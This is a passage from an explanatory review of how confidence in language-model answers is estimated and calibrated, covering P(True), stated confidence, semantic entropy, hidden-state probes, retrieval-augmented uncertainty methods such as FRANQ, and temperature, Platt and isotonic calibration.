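Here α is the log-odds that a claim is true before anyone looks at it, which is 0 if half the claims are true. If a ten-token claim has a log-probability of −20 after the first opening and −26 after the second, E is 0.6 and the rating is 0.65. The researchers average E over five pairs of openings, so each claim takes ten passes through the model.

The study tested 24 models of up to 14 billion parameters on about 6,000 true and false statements, each translated into eight languages. The difference between the two scores worked better than the "true" score alone, with an average AUROC of 0.69 rather than 0.63. It reached 0.78 in English, but 0.58 in Hindi and 0.60 in Thai. None of the nine other methods did much better in those two languages.

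Hindi and Thai nevertheless had the lowest calibration errors, at about 0.06 compared with 0.16 in English. This was because most ratings in those two languages were near 0.5, and about half the statements in the collection were true. Their Brier scores were close to 0.25, the score that a constant rating of 0.5 would get.

### Asking the model whether it is right

Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), which turns any answer into a question with two options:

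1. The model answers the question.
2. A new prompt shows it the question and the answer, and asks whether the answer is true or false.
3. The rating is the probability that the model gives to "True".

They tried this on trivia, arithmetic, mathematical word problems, computer code and a word-prediction task. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, could tell many of its right answers from its wrong ones, and larger models did this better than smaller ones. Models tended to rate their own answers as plausible, so showing them several of their other attempts before asking about a particular answer helped. Worked examples in the prompt also helped, mainly by improving calibration rather than discrimination.

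The raw rating can be misleading when a model puts much of its probability on neither option. If it gives 0.30 to "True", 0.10 to "False" and the rest to other ways of starting a reply, the raw rating is 0.30, although "True" has three times the probability of "False". Dividing the rating by the sum of the two probabilities, as for a language-model judge's support score, gives 0.75. In the tests by Srey and colleagues, this change raised the average AUROC from 0.59 to 0.69, level with their own method.

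Stated confidence is simpler still, because the user just asks the model for a number from 1 to 100. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model. It was asked which UK city was the first to be a European City of Culture, in 1990. The right answer is Glasgow. The model wrote in its reasoning that it was not entirely certain, then answered York with a confidence of 85.

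Such overconfidence was typical of the model's answers on SimpleQA. It got about 7 per cent of the questions right, and its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.66, which implies an average confidence of around 0.7. Stated confidence still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, a large set of quiz questions, it had an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.64 for the probability of the answer's words. Across three other question sets, stated confidence averaged 0.72 and word probability 0.59.

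It is less clear what a model's stated confidence measures. Xi and colleagues cite work by Kumaran in which the stated number predicted whether a model would submit or withhold an answer far better than it predicted whether the answer was right. On this view, a confidence of 85 reflects the model's readiness to commit to an answer. Researchers have trained models to state better-calibrated numbers, but this training needs a better signal for the models to copy.

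### Repeating the question

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If a model hasn't learned when a museum opened, the dates it gives when asked repeatedly should vary widely.

Counting different strings would exaggerate the scatter, because "1986" and "It opened in 1986" mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), therefore measures disagreement between meanings. The model answers several times. An entailment classifier then puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other. Finally, with p_c as the share of group c,

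semantic entropy = −Σ p_c ln p_c

(The original method weights the answers by their probabilities. Simple counts also work, and don't require access to the probabilities.)

Suppose a model gives ten answers about the Marley museum, of which seven mean 1986, two mean 1987 and one means 1981. The entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Ten different answers would give the maximum entropy, ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. Now suppose another model answers 1987, the wrong year, all ten times. There is one group with a share of 1, so the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0, the best possible score. By this measure, the second model looks more trustworthy than the one that usually gave the right year.

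Farquhar and colleagues developed the method further in *Nature* in 2024 to detect what they called confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) credits it with strong detection across tasks, but notes that high entropy doesn't show why the model is uncertain. Low entropy shows only that the model's answers are consistent.

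### Errors that repeat

Models are likely to be consistently wrong about some things because they learn from text in which people are consistently wrong. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built TruthfulQA in 2021 to test this, with questions such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The best model they tried was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for people. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones, presumably because they had learned the popular errors better.

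Later models at least partly broke that pattern. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models no longer did worse when they saw the possible answers before choosing, and OpenAI reported large gains in 2023 after training GPT-4 on human feedback. The problem for confidence signals remained. When *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied semantic entropy to TruthfulQA, with five answers per question, average entropy was 0.06 for right answers and 0.12 for wrong ones, and the AUROC was only 0.58. The models stated misconceptions almost as consistently as facts.

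The same happens with ordinary questions. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, took each model's main answer and drew fifteen more. They called an error self-consistent if all sixteen answers meant the same thing. They then tested how well each signal separated right answers from errors of each kind, using quiz and science questions and four models from 2024. These are the average AUROCs:

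| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the words | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Internal-state classifier | 0.89 | 0.75 |

The 0.46 follows almost by definition. A self-consistent error has an entropy of about zero, so a right answer can at best look equally trustworthy, and it looks less trustworthy if it varies at all between repeats. The declines in the other rows are more informative because those methods never compare repeated answers.

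In comparisons of models from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If the trend continues, a growing share of the remaining errors will pass an agreement check.

Reasoning pushes in the same direction. Althoubi had models answer each problem eight times and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If n answers are wrong and n_a of them give the particular wrong answer a, this is

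C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

With five wrong answers, four of them identical, C is (4 × 3) / (5 × 4) = 0.6. Switching reasoning on raised C in all ten comparisons, which covered two sizes of Qwen3 and five sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions. On one mathematics set, C rose from 0.38 to 0.51 in the smaller model. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right, from 37 to 14 per cent. A reasoning model is therefore wrong less often, but when it is wrong, its other attempts are more likely to repeat the mistake.

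Even the strongest models still make scattered errors, and repeating the question still catches those. In November 2026 Google DeepMind published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether models get easy questions right every time. It has 544 prompts in groups of four closely related variants, with tasks such as counting mugs in a picture or following a simple rule. The researchers ran 18 models on the prompts repeatedly. The top five got 96 to 98 per cent of single attempts right, and each could solve at least one prompt in every group. When a group counted only if the model succeeded consistently across attempts and variants, the five averaged 85.8 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4 per cent, ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026).

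These figures don't estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the designers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts, and 73 per cent of the wrong answers concerned pictures. But the gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time means that a model's answers to the same easy task are often inconsistent, and semantic entropy can detect this kind of error.

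### Reading the internal state

As a model processes text, each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called the hidden state. A classifier that takes the hidden state at a chosen layer and token as input is usually called a probe. It is trained on answers already marked right or wrong, and can be as simple as the logistic regression that IBM used for Watson, with the hidden state in place of the scores. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, found that more complicated classifiers rarely improved the AUROC by more than 0.01 in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

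Xi and colleagues trained such a probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions, reading the hidden state after the model had finished reasoning and just before it wrote its answer. They then compared the probe with the model's stated confidence on 1,000 questions from each of four sets, with ten answers per question. For Qwen3-14B:

| Questions | Answers right | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe |
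|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The most impressive result is on EntityQuestions, which asks for simple facts about particular people, places and works. The model was right far less often there than on the training questions, but the probe's ratings fell accordingly, and its AUROC was 0.91. The probe's calibration error on SimpleQA is less impressive. Only 6.6 per cent of the answers were right, so rating every answer 0 would have given an error of 0.066, slightly better than the probe's.

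These AUROCs pool answers to different questions, so a probe can score well just by detecting which questions the model can answer. Xi and colleagues checked this by comparing right and wrong answers to the *same* question. The probe's AUROC fell to 0.65 for one model and 0.64 for another, no better than counting how often each answer appeared. Picking the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as taking the majority answer. Similarly, Althoubi tested 280 combinations of model, question set and method for weighting votes by confidence, and none reliably beat a plain majority vote.

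### Knowledge of errors, or familiarity?

Some researchers conclude from the success of probes that models contain more information about their own errors than their words convey. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Correctness Is a Direction*, using an even simpler method. They took fifty questions with right and wrong answers, averaged the difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers, and scored new answers by how far they lay in that direction. Five small models picked the true answer from TruthfulQA's options 29 to 40 per cent of the time when choosing by word probability, and 72 to 81 per cent of the time when choosing by the new scores.

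If the models contain a general representation of truth, a direction learned from one kind of question should work on others, but the directions worked only on similar material. A direction learned from school science questions helped on other factual exams but failed on TruthfulQA, and in two of the three models examined, the directions for different tasks were nearly at right angles. The high TruthfulQA scores came from directions learned on TruthfulQA itself, where true answers often deny a popular belief, and fifty examples may be enough to learn to recognize a denial. Armstrong and colleagues' paper also appears under the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so they may have revised their conclusion.

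The rival explanation is that probes detect whether the model is drawing on something it has learned, rather than whether its answer is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reaches this conclusion by tracing how models produce right and wrong answers. Some errors have no real connection to the subject, and detectors catch these well. Others come from the same process of recall as right answers. A model that dates the Marley museum to 1981, for example, would be recalling a year that is linked to him. Detectors are worse at catching these errors, which are more common for popular subjects.

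A probe may be able to predict a model's errors from the question alone, because some questions, such as those about obscure villages, are hard for every model. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) identifies several cues in the question, including its type and wording too vague to have one right answer. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of financial questions, similarly warns that reported progress depends heavily on how researchers build their tests. Kadavath and colleagues had raised the problem in 2022, when they trained models to predict before answering whether they would be right. They compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different texts. Each predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, which suggests some self-knowledge, but training a model on its own record instead of the other's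 made only a small difference.

The translated statements offer some evidence of hidden knowledge. Srey and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to give Hindi claims the same contrast scores that it gave their English translations, without telling it which claims were true. On new Hindi claims, its AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.71, compared with 0.88 in English. The model had evidently learned many facts that its ordinary Hindi scores did not reflect. The results also show how much the signal depends on phrasing, since the English and Hindi statements have the same meaning.

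Familiarity explains most of the results better, including why probes recognise the questions a model can answer but are poor at choosing between its answers to the same question, and why they miss confident misconceptions. Xi and colleagues looked for such misconceptions by asking multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. When Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe still gave that answer an average rating of 0.67. Measuring familiarity is useful because many errors come from ignorance, but a high rating is weak evidence that what the model learned was correct.

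Tan and colleagues' proposed remedy is also evidence against the idea that a model has privileged knowledge of itself. They showed each answer to a second model and trained a probe on that model's hidden state. Combining this probe with one trained on the first model's hidden state raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75 to 0.83. This helped because models often make different consistent errors. Llama 3.1-70B made the same consistent error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong.

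They also tested whether other models could help detect errors in science answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A probe on the Qwen model's own hidden state had an AUROC of 0.83 for self-consistent errors. Probes on two 3-billion-parameter models that only read the answers reached 0.81, so most of what the first probe detected could also be detected without access to the answering model's hidden state. A probe on a 72-billion-parameter model that read the answers reached 0.87, and the best mixture of the two models' hidden states gave no weight to the answering model's.

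## How should support from a text and the model's confidence be combined?

Most of the results in the last section come from models that answered from memory. When a search step adds passages, the same confidence signals change, whether or not the passages contain the answer. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, measured this on PopQA, a set of short factual questions that are often about obscure subjects. They had two models answer each question ten times and calculated the semantic entropy, which is low when the answers agree in meaning:

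| Model | No passage | Irrelevant passage | Passages from a search | Right passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.86 | 4.37 | 3.30 | 3.19 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.66 | 3.73 | 3.53 | 3.26 |

(These figures can exceed 2.30, the maximum given earlier for ten answers, because this version takes a plain average of the negative logarithms of the groups' probabilities.)

Both models became more certain when given an irrelevant passage, though only the right passage should have that effect. By another measure, based on how much the ten answers differ in meaning, Mistral was slightly more certain with an irrelevant passage than with the right one.

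The overall fall in entropy must come from questions where the irrelevant passage changed Llama 2's answer, because average entropy rose from 3.90 to 4.32 on questions where the answer stayed the same. When the answer changed, the model may have copied a name from the passage or replied that the passage doesn't say. Either reply could easily come out much the same ten times in a row.

### When the passage and the model's memory disagree

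Soudani and colleagues propose five conditions that a measure of uncertainty should meet when a passage is added. Suppose a model answers the question about the Marley museum twice, once from memory and once with the Daily Gleaner report, which supports 1986. In the fifth row an unrelated passage replaces the report. The last column gives Llama 2's average semantic entropy on PopQA questions of each kind, before and after adding passages:

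| | From memory | With the passage | Uncertainty should | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1986 | 1986 | fall | 3.79 → 3.16 |
| 2 | 1987 | 1987 | rise | 4.10 → 3.38 |
| 3 | 1987 | 1986 | fall | 5.09 → 3.01 |
| 4 | 1986 | 1987 | rise | 4.19 → 3.41 |
| 5 | 1986 | 1986 | stay about the same | 3.90 → 4.32 |

Entropy fell in rows 2 and 4, where it should have risen, and so did the six other measures the researchers tried. A model therefore looks more certain than before when it keeps a wrong answer despite the passage or gives up a right one.

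These conditions describe how a model's confidence should follow support from a passage, so they are a reliable guide to truth only when the passage is true. If the Jamaica Observer article replaces the Gleaner report, a model that switches from 1986 to 1987 belongs in row 3, and its uncertainty should fall even though its new answer is false.

The researchers' correction uses a support checker. Let *same* be the degree to which the two answers mean the same thing, s₁ the support for the answer from memory, and s₂ the support for the answer given with the passage, all between 0 and 1. With MiniCheck as the checker,

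corrected uncertainty = (1.2 − 0.05 × same − 0.05 × s₁ − 0.9 × s₂) × uncertainty

The four constants were chosen using 300 marked questions from each question set. If the model answers 1986 both times and the support score is 0.95, the factor is about 0.25. If it answers 1987 both times and the support score is 0.05, the factor is about 1.10. Nearly all the correction comes from s₂, so in practice the method multiplies the model's uncertainty by the lack of support for its answer.

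For Llama 2, the correction raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA, from 0.67 to 0.76 on Natural Questions (questions that people typed into Google) and from 0.73 to 0.80 on TriviaQA. It did much less to make the measures meet the conditions they had failed. On PopQA, the share of questions meeting condition 2 stayed at 32 per cent because the correction factor can't exceed 1.2. Multiplying 3.38 by 1.2 gives 4.06, still below the 4.10 from before the passage was added. AUROC can still improve because it compares only answers given with passages, so the model's certainty without them doesn't affect it.

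### Tests on newer models

Both models are small, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 and Qwen3 80B on questions that each model answered correctly both with and without relevant passages. This is the first condition, so confidence should have risen. It rose significantly in seven of the twelve pairings of model and question set, and fell slightly in four of the other five.

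Later tests with irrelevant passages mostly found the opposite of the Llama 2 result. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that ten useless passages spread a model's confidence over more answers and worsened its calibration. They also led the model to miss or refuse questions that it could answer from memory. When one of the ten passages was useful, calibration was very good. *URAG* (2026) added ten random documents to the ten that a search had found, and both accuracy and certainty dropped for most systems on two of three sets of tasks. *I Don't Know* (2026) tested four versions of a question-answering system on 30 questions with irrelevant passages. The versions built on a GPT model replied "I don't know" in 114 of 120 runs, and those built on a Mistral model did so in all 120.

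The original test used a single irrelevant passage and compared ten answers. None of these tests repeats that setup, so some of the disagreement may come from the methods. The disagreement is still enough to rule out a fixed correction for the effect of passages. Anyone who wants to use a model's confidence to judge how far to trust its answers has to measure that confidence on the same model, with the kind of passages it will receive.

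### Estimating each term separately

Fadeeva and colleagues keep the two kinds of evidence apart for longer. Their method, FRANQ, follows the identity for P(true) given at the start:

rating = s × r₁ + (1 − s) × r₂

Here s is the probability that the passages support the claim, r₁ is the chance that it is true if they do, and r₂ is the chance that it is true if they don't. Each term has its own estimate:

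| Term | Claims in long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| s | AlignScore | AlignScore, with the question in front of the answer |
| r₁ | Probability of the claim's words, with the passages present | Semantic entropy |
| r₂ | Probability of the same words, with the passages removed | Spread in meaning of repeated answers |

A supported claim still needs r₁ because the model may have taken the wrong name or date from a passage. To compute r₂, the program runs the model again on its own answer, without the passages, and records the word probabilities. If the claim came from the model's memory, including the passages can only make these probabilities less informative. For unsupported claims by Llama 3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, word probability had an AUROC of 0.67 without the passages and 0.54 with them.

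The value of s is often intermediate, with more than 40 per cent of claims scoring between 0.1 and 0.9. For example, one passage stated that most chestnuts ripen within a 10–30 day period in late August and September, and the model wrote that this period was the best time to harvest them. AlignScore gave that claim 0.61. FRANQ generally did worse when the researchers rounded the scores to 0 or 1. AlignScore had a calibration error of only 0.05 as an estimate of support, but 0.40 as an estimate of truth on the same kind of long answers.

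The raw values of r₁ and r₂ are usually far too low, because the probability of a claim shrinks with its length. FRANQ corrects them with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to answers already marked true or false. It fits one function to supported claims and another to unsupported ones. Suppose that a claim has s = 0.2, a probability of 0.30 with the passages and 0.05 without them. The raw rating is

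0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10

If 95 per cent of marked supported claims with the first score were true, and 85 per cent of unsupported ones with the second, the rating becomes

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.87

This step also builds the reliability of the source into the rating. The function for r₁ reflects how often supported claims were true when the passages came from Wikipedia, so it would overestimate how often claims supported by a less reliable source are true.

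### Where the method wins and where it doesn't

The long answers described earlier responded to 76 questions. Of these, 44 were the questions in an existing collection that had produced the most unsupported claims. GPT-4 wrote the other 32, including one about how solar power generates electricity. For short answers, the researchers used 1,000 test questions each from TriviaQA, SimpleQA, Natural Questions and PopQA, with five Wikipedia passages per question.

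Few of the claims in the long answers were false, so the researchers scored each method by how well it found the false ones. They used PR-AUC, which goes down each method's list of claims, starting with the least trusted, and averages the share of false claims among those flagged so far. A random order would score about the same as the overall share of false claims.

| Model, long answers | Random order | FRANQ | Best other method |
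|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.060 | 0.140 | 0.124 |
| Falcon 3B | 0.062 | 0.173 | 0.162 |
| Llama 8B | 0.053 | 0.081 | 0.102 |
| Gemma 4B | 0.060 | 0.090 | 0.112 |

FRANQ won on two models and lost on two. A variant that fits its functions to all claims together, without separating supported from unsupported, had the best score on Gemma (0.150) but did worse than a random order on Llama 8B (0.043). Even the winning scores are low, and an editor who checked claims in the order these methods rank them would spend most of the time on true ones.

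On short answers, FRANQ had the highest average PR-AUC on all four models, but its lead over the next best method was only 0.002 to 0.022. For Llama 3B, the next best method measured only how much repeated answers differed, so adding a support checker gained almost nothing there. The researchers also chose the measures for r₁ and r₂ by comparing results on these kinds of questions, which may have slightly inflated FRANQ's scores.

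More encouragingly, FRANQ did better on short answers with all four models than XGBoost, a general method that builds decision trees from examples, when XGBoost learned from the same three signals. The identity already gives the formula for combining the signals, so FRANQ needs marked answers only to adjust their scales. About 300 marked claims were enough for long answers and about 120 for short ones.

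### How good were the labels?

Testing a rating requires verdicts on which claims are true, and none existed for long answers. A version of GPT-4o with web search therefore labelled each claim as true, false or unverifiable. In a random sample checked against human verdicts, about 90 per cent of its "true" labels were right, but only about 40 per cent of its "false" and "unverifiable" labels were. Student volunteers then rechecked every claim labelled false or unverifiable, 359 of them for Llama 3B. This raised the overall accuracy of the labels on Llama 3B's claims from 78 to 91 per cent.

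Nobody rechecked the claims that GPT-4o had labelled true. Llama 3B's output included 1,423 of these. If a tenth of the labels were wrong, about 140 claims counted as true that a person would have called false or unverifiable, while only about 100 claims counted as false. The one-in-ten error rate is a rough estimate because it comes from a sample of 100 claims, and two people who labelled that sample agreed on only 87. But some of the false alarms from FRANQ and the other methods may have been real errors, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between methods mean little.

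### Passages that are wrong

Fadeeva and colleagues also damaged the passages on purpose, using Llama 3B and the short questions. In one test they replaced half the passages with unrelated ones. In another, GPT-4o rewrote half of them with false dates, people, places or events. The scores below show how much a rating helps when a system discards up to half of its answers, with 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one:

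| Rating | Half the passages unrelated | Half the passages falsified |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore alone | 0.234 | −0.028 |
| Memory alone (probability without passages) | 0.220 | 0.412 |
| Semantic entropy alone | 0.537 | 0.447 |
| FRANQ | 0.553 | 0.478 |

When the passages were falsified, support from the text did not indicate whether an answer was true. The model's memory became much more useful, presumably because the model had learned many of the original facts in training. Memory would help less with events too recent to be in the training data.

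For the score in the last column, FRANQ estimated r₁ by the claim's probability without the passages instead of by semantic entropy. A claim that the passages support therefore gets a low rating if the model gives it a low probability without them. By contrast, Soudani and colleagues' third condition requires uncertainty to fall when a model abandons its own answer for the passage's. Which rule is better depends on how reliable the source is, so a user has to know this before choosing. Neither method takes reliability as an input, although the formulas given earlier for weighing sources could supply it.

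### Adding the signals up

A simpler design gives each signal a weight and adds them. Kamthan (2026), in *AB-RAG*, describes a system that searches for more passages when its confidence in an answer is below 0.6:

confidence = 0.7 × certainty + 0.05 × similarity + 0.25 × spread

Certainty is the average probability of the answer's tokens, or the share of repeated answers that agree. Similarity compares the answer with the passages as lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Spread is the variance of the relevance scores that a ranking program gives to the passages. Kamthan reports how well certainty and the weighted sum separate right answers from wrong ones:

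| Model and question set | Certainty alone (AUROC) | Weighted sum (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, HotpotQA | 0.607 | 0.600 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HotpotQA | 0.651 | 0.644 |
| Claude Haiku, HotpotQA | 0.769 | 0.682 |
| Claude Haiku, TriviaQA | 0.776 | 0.733 |

The sum did worse than its largest component every time. (The columns may not cover exactly the same answers, because the system can change an answer after a further search.) Similarity was part of the problem. Its AUROC for Claude Haiku was 0.35 and 0.37, which is worse than guessing. Kamthan attributes this to the mismatch between answers of a word or two and passages of a hundred words. Similarity is also a poor measure of support, since "1986" and "1987" are about equally similar to a passage on the opening of a museum. Kamthan suggests an entailment check instead.

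Even with a better signal in the sum, an extreme certainty value would decide the result by itself. An answer with a certainty of 1 scores at least 0.7 and passes even if no passage supports it, while one with a certainty of 0 scores at most 0.3 and fails even if every passage supports it. FRANQ instead uses support to choose which confidence measure counts, so a model's certainty about a passage it has misread isn't taken as evidence that it knows the answer.

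### Rating the passages instead of the answer

Some methods look only at the question and the passages. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, train a small program to predict how useful a passage will be to a particular model. For each training question:

1. The model answers using one passage at a time.
2. Another language model judges whether the answer is right, which gives a = 1 or a = 0.
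3. An entailment classifier scores from 0 to 1 how well the passage supports the answer, which gives e.
4. The passage's utility is (a + e) / 2.

The program learns to predict these utilities, and it rates a new answer by the highest utility predicted for any of its passages. In one example, the question was who sings "Does He Love You" with Reba McEntire. The model correctly answered Linda Davis when given a passage about that song, but named other singers when given passages about a later album of duets. The program scored the first passage 4.1 and the others about −3.9 (its scores have no fixed range).

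A passage gets a utility of 0.5 if it supports a wrong answer, or if it leads the model to a right answer without supporting it. Training the ranking of passages on support alone lowered the average AUROC for Gemma 2 9B from 0.79 to 0.71. Training without the ranking, only on whether answers were right, gave 0.77, so most of the useful information came from the judgments of correctness.

Across three models and six question sets, passage utility had a higher AUROC than P(True) in 14 of 18 cases. Its advantage was largest on questions about things that don't exist, where the AUROCs for Gemma were 0.81 with passage utility and 0.62 with P(True). It did clearly worse for Llama 3.1 on TriviaQA, with 0.78 against 0.88, perhaps because that model could answer many of the questions correctly whatever the passages contained. Passage utility doesn't depend on the model's answer, so if a model answers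 1986 on one attempt and 1987 on the next, both answers get the same score.

*Sufficient Context* (2024), by Joren and colleagues, addresses the narrower question of whether the passages contain enough information to give a definite answer. A judge can decide this without seeing any answer. Cedella Marley's Facebook photographs are not enough to answer the question of when the museum opened, but the Jamaica Observer article is, even though the answer it gives is wrong.

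This test is most needed when passages are on the subject but incomplete. In *I Don't Know*, a plain system built on a GPT model answered 22 of 30 questions confidently when it had relevant passages and 19 when the passages were incomplete. Some of those 19 answers may have been right, but the system answered confidently almost as often when information was missing, even though it nearly always declined when the passages were irrelevant.

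### Confidence in the search

The easiest signal to obtain is the score that a search program gives each passage for its match with the question. Many systems keep only passages above a fixed score. *The Magnitude Mirage* (Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) tested, for 11 search programs, whether the top score shows that a search has found at least one relevant document. On ordinary subject searches, the top score worked fairly well for some programs, with AUROCs up to 0.75. On questions that need logical reasoning, AUROCs ranged from 0.52 to 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. Modern search programs learn mainly to match meaning, and a document can closely match the wording of a question but still fail one of its requirements.

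The gap between the top score and the 25th did better, at 0.61 to 0.65 on the reasoning questions. If the top score is 0.85 and the other scores are nearly as high, the program has probably found many documents on the subject but none that stands out. A top score of 0.85 followed by a steep drop is a better sign. The researchers then had Qwen3.6-27B answer 1,384 of these questions using the passages each search program found. Overall, 63.5 per cent of its answers were right. The figure was 65.8 per cent for the tenth of answers with the highest top scores and 74.1 per cent for the tenth with the largest gaps.

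*Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called conformal prediction to try to put a guarantee on search scores. The method takes questions whose source document is known, collects the scores of the correct passages, and sets a threshold that 90 per cent of these scores exceed. If new questions resemble the old ones, about 90 per cent of their correct passages will also score above the threshold. The paper also describes this as a 90 per cent chance that a passage above the threshold comes from the right source, but that doesn't follow, because a threshold low enough to let through every correct passage could also let through most of the wrong ones.

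The guarantee also depends on the search finding the correct passages. The search often missed them on two sets of financial questions, TAT-QA and FinQA. There, filtering lowered the share of answers that GPT-3.5 rated consistent, from 65 to 50 per cent on TAT-QA and from 60 to 50 per cent on FinQA. On ExpertQA, where the search worked well, filtering raised the share from 53 to 60 per cent. Filtering made no difference on Natural Questions.

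Geissler and colleagues add a classifier that uses the answering model's attention to each passage as it writes. Its AUROC for detecting inconsistent answers was at most 0.77. Including attention to the question and the instructions raised this to 0.82, but the researchers advise against it because the classifier may only be learning that financial questions tend to get inconsistent answers.

### How much there is to gain

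A system could also use the model's confidence to decide whether to use the passages at all. Lee, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA*, tested this with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and 2,860 questions that GPT-5.5 had written from a collection of documents. Each model answered both from memory and with a search of the same documents. The probability that a model assigned to the words in its memory answers separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.81, about as good as many of the signals above.

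The models' confidence did not help in choosing between an answer from the passages and one from memory. The models got roughly three-quarters or more of the questions right with passages, and only 6 to 8 per cent from memory. The answer from memory was right and the answer from the passages wrong on only 5 to 14 of the 2,860 questions, so even a perfect choice between them would have gained less than one percentage point over always using the passages. On encyclopedia articles, always using the passages gave 81 per cent right answers, while a policy that chose partly by confidence gave 75 per cent.

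When questions are written from the documents that a system searches, they favour the passages as heavily as any test could. The long answers that Fadeeva and colleagues studied are near the other extreme, since most claims in them came from the model's memory and most of those were true. A combined rating helps most between these extremes, where the passages and the model's memory are each right about things that the other gets wrong.

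## Why are trust ratings hard to calibrate?

FRANQ could turn a raw rating of 0.10 into 0.87 because it used a few hundred claims already marked true or false. The usual corrections all depend on such a collection, called a calibration set. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to find marked answers that resemble the ones people will later want rated, and to be sure they were marked correctly.

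### Rescaling finished ratings

Two of the three common corrections start from the log-odds of a rating p, z = ln(p / (1 − p)). A rating of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.20, and a rating of 0.6 has 0.41.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant, T:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

Platt scaling uses two constants, so it can also shift every rating up or down:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−(az + b)))

Isotonic regression assumes only that the share of true answers never falls as the rating rises. It fits a step function f that never falls and has the smallest possible Σ (f(p) − y)², where p is the rating and y is 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes it as sorting ratings into bins and using the data to set the bin edges.

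Here is what each does to the twenty answers from the first section, ten rated 0.9 and ten rated 0.6:

| Original rating | Share true | Temperature (T = 2.6) | Platt (a = 0.25, b = 0.31) | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A temperature above 1 pulls every rating towards 0.5. This corrects the ratings of 0.9, which were too high, but it makes the ratings of 0.6 too low, when they were already correct. Platt scaling has a second constant, so it can fit both groups.

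Temperature scaling divides each log-odds by the same positive number, so it can't change the order of the answers, and AUROC stays at 0.555. This holds strictly only when each answer has a single log-odds, though Kumaran and colleagues state it as a general property. When a question has four options, the calculation uses the model's probabilities for all four, and the order can change. Suppose the model gives the options of one question probabilities of 0.72, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.09, and those of another 0.51, 0.49 and almost nothing for the other two. At T = 2, the top probabilities become 0.48 and 0.505, so the second question now ranks above the first.

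Isotonic regression can merge groups of answers that have different ratings, but it can't reverse their order. Suppose eight of ten answers rated 0.6 are true, but only seven of ten answers with a higher rating are. The method would give all twenty answers a rating of 0.75, the fraction that are true across both groups.

A correction with many adjustable constants can make calibration worse. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared corrections on classifiers of images and documents. For one network that sorted pictures into 100 classes, temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 16.5 to 1.3 per cent, and isotonic regression cut it to 5.0. A method with thousands of constants raised the error to 25.5 per cent because it fitted chance patterns in a small calibration set.

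### Training a model to state its confidence

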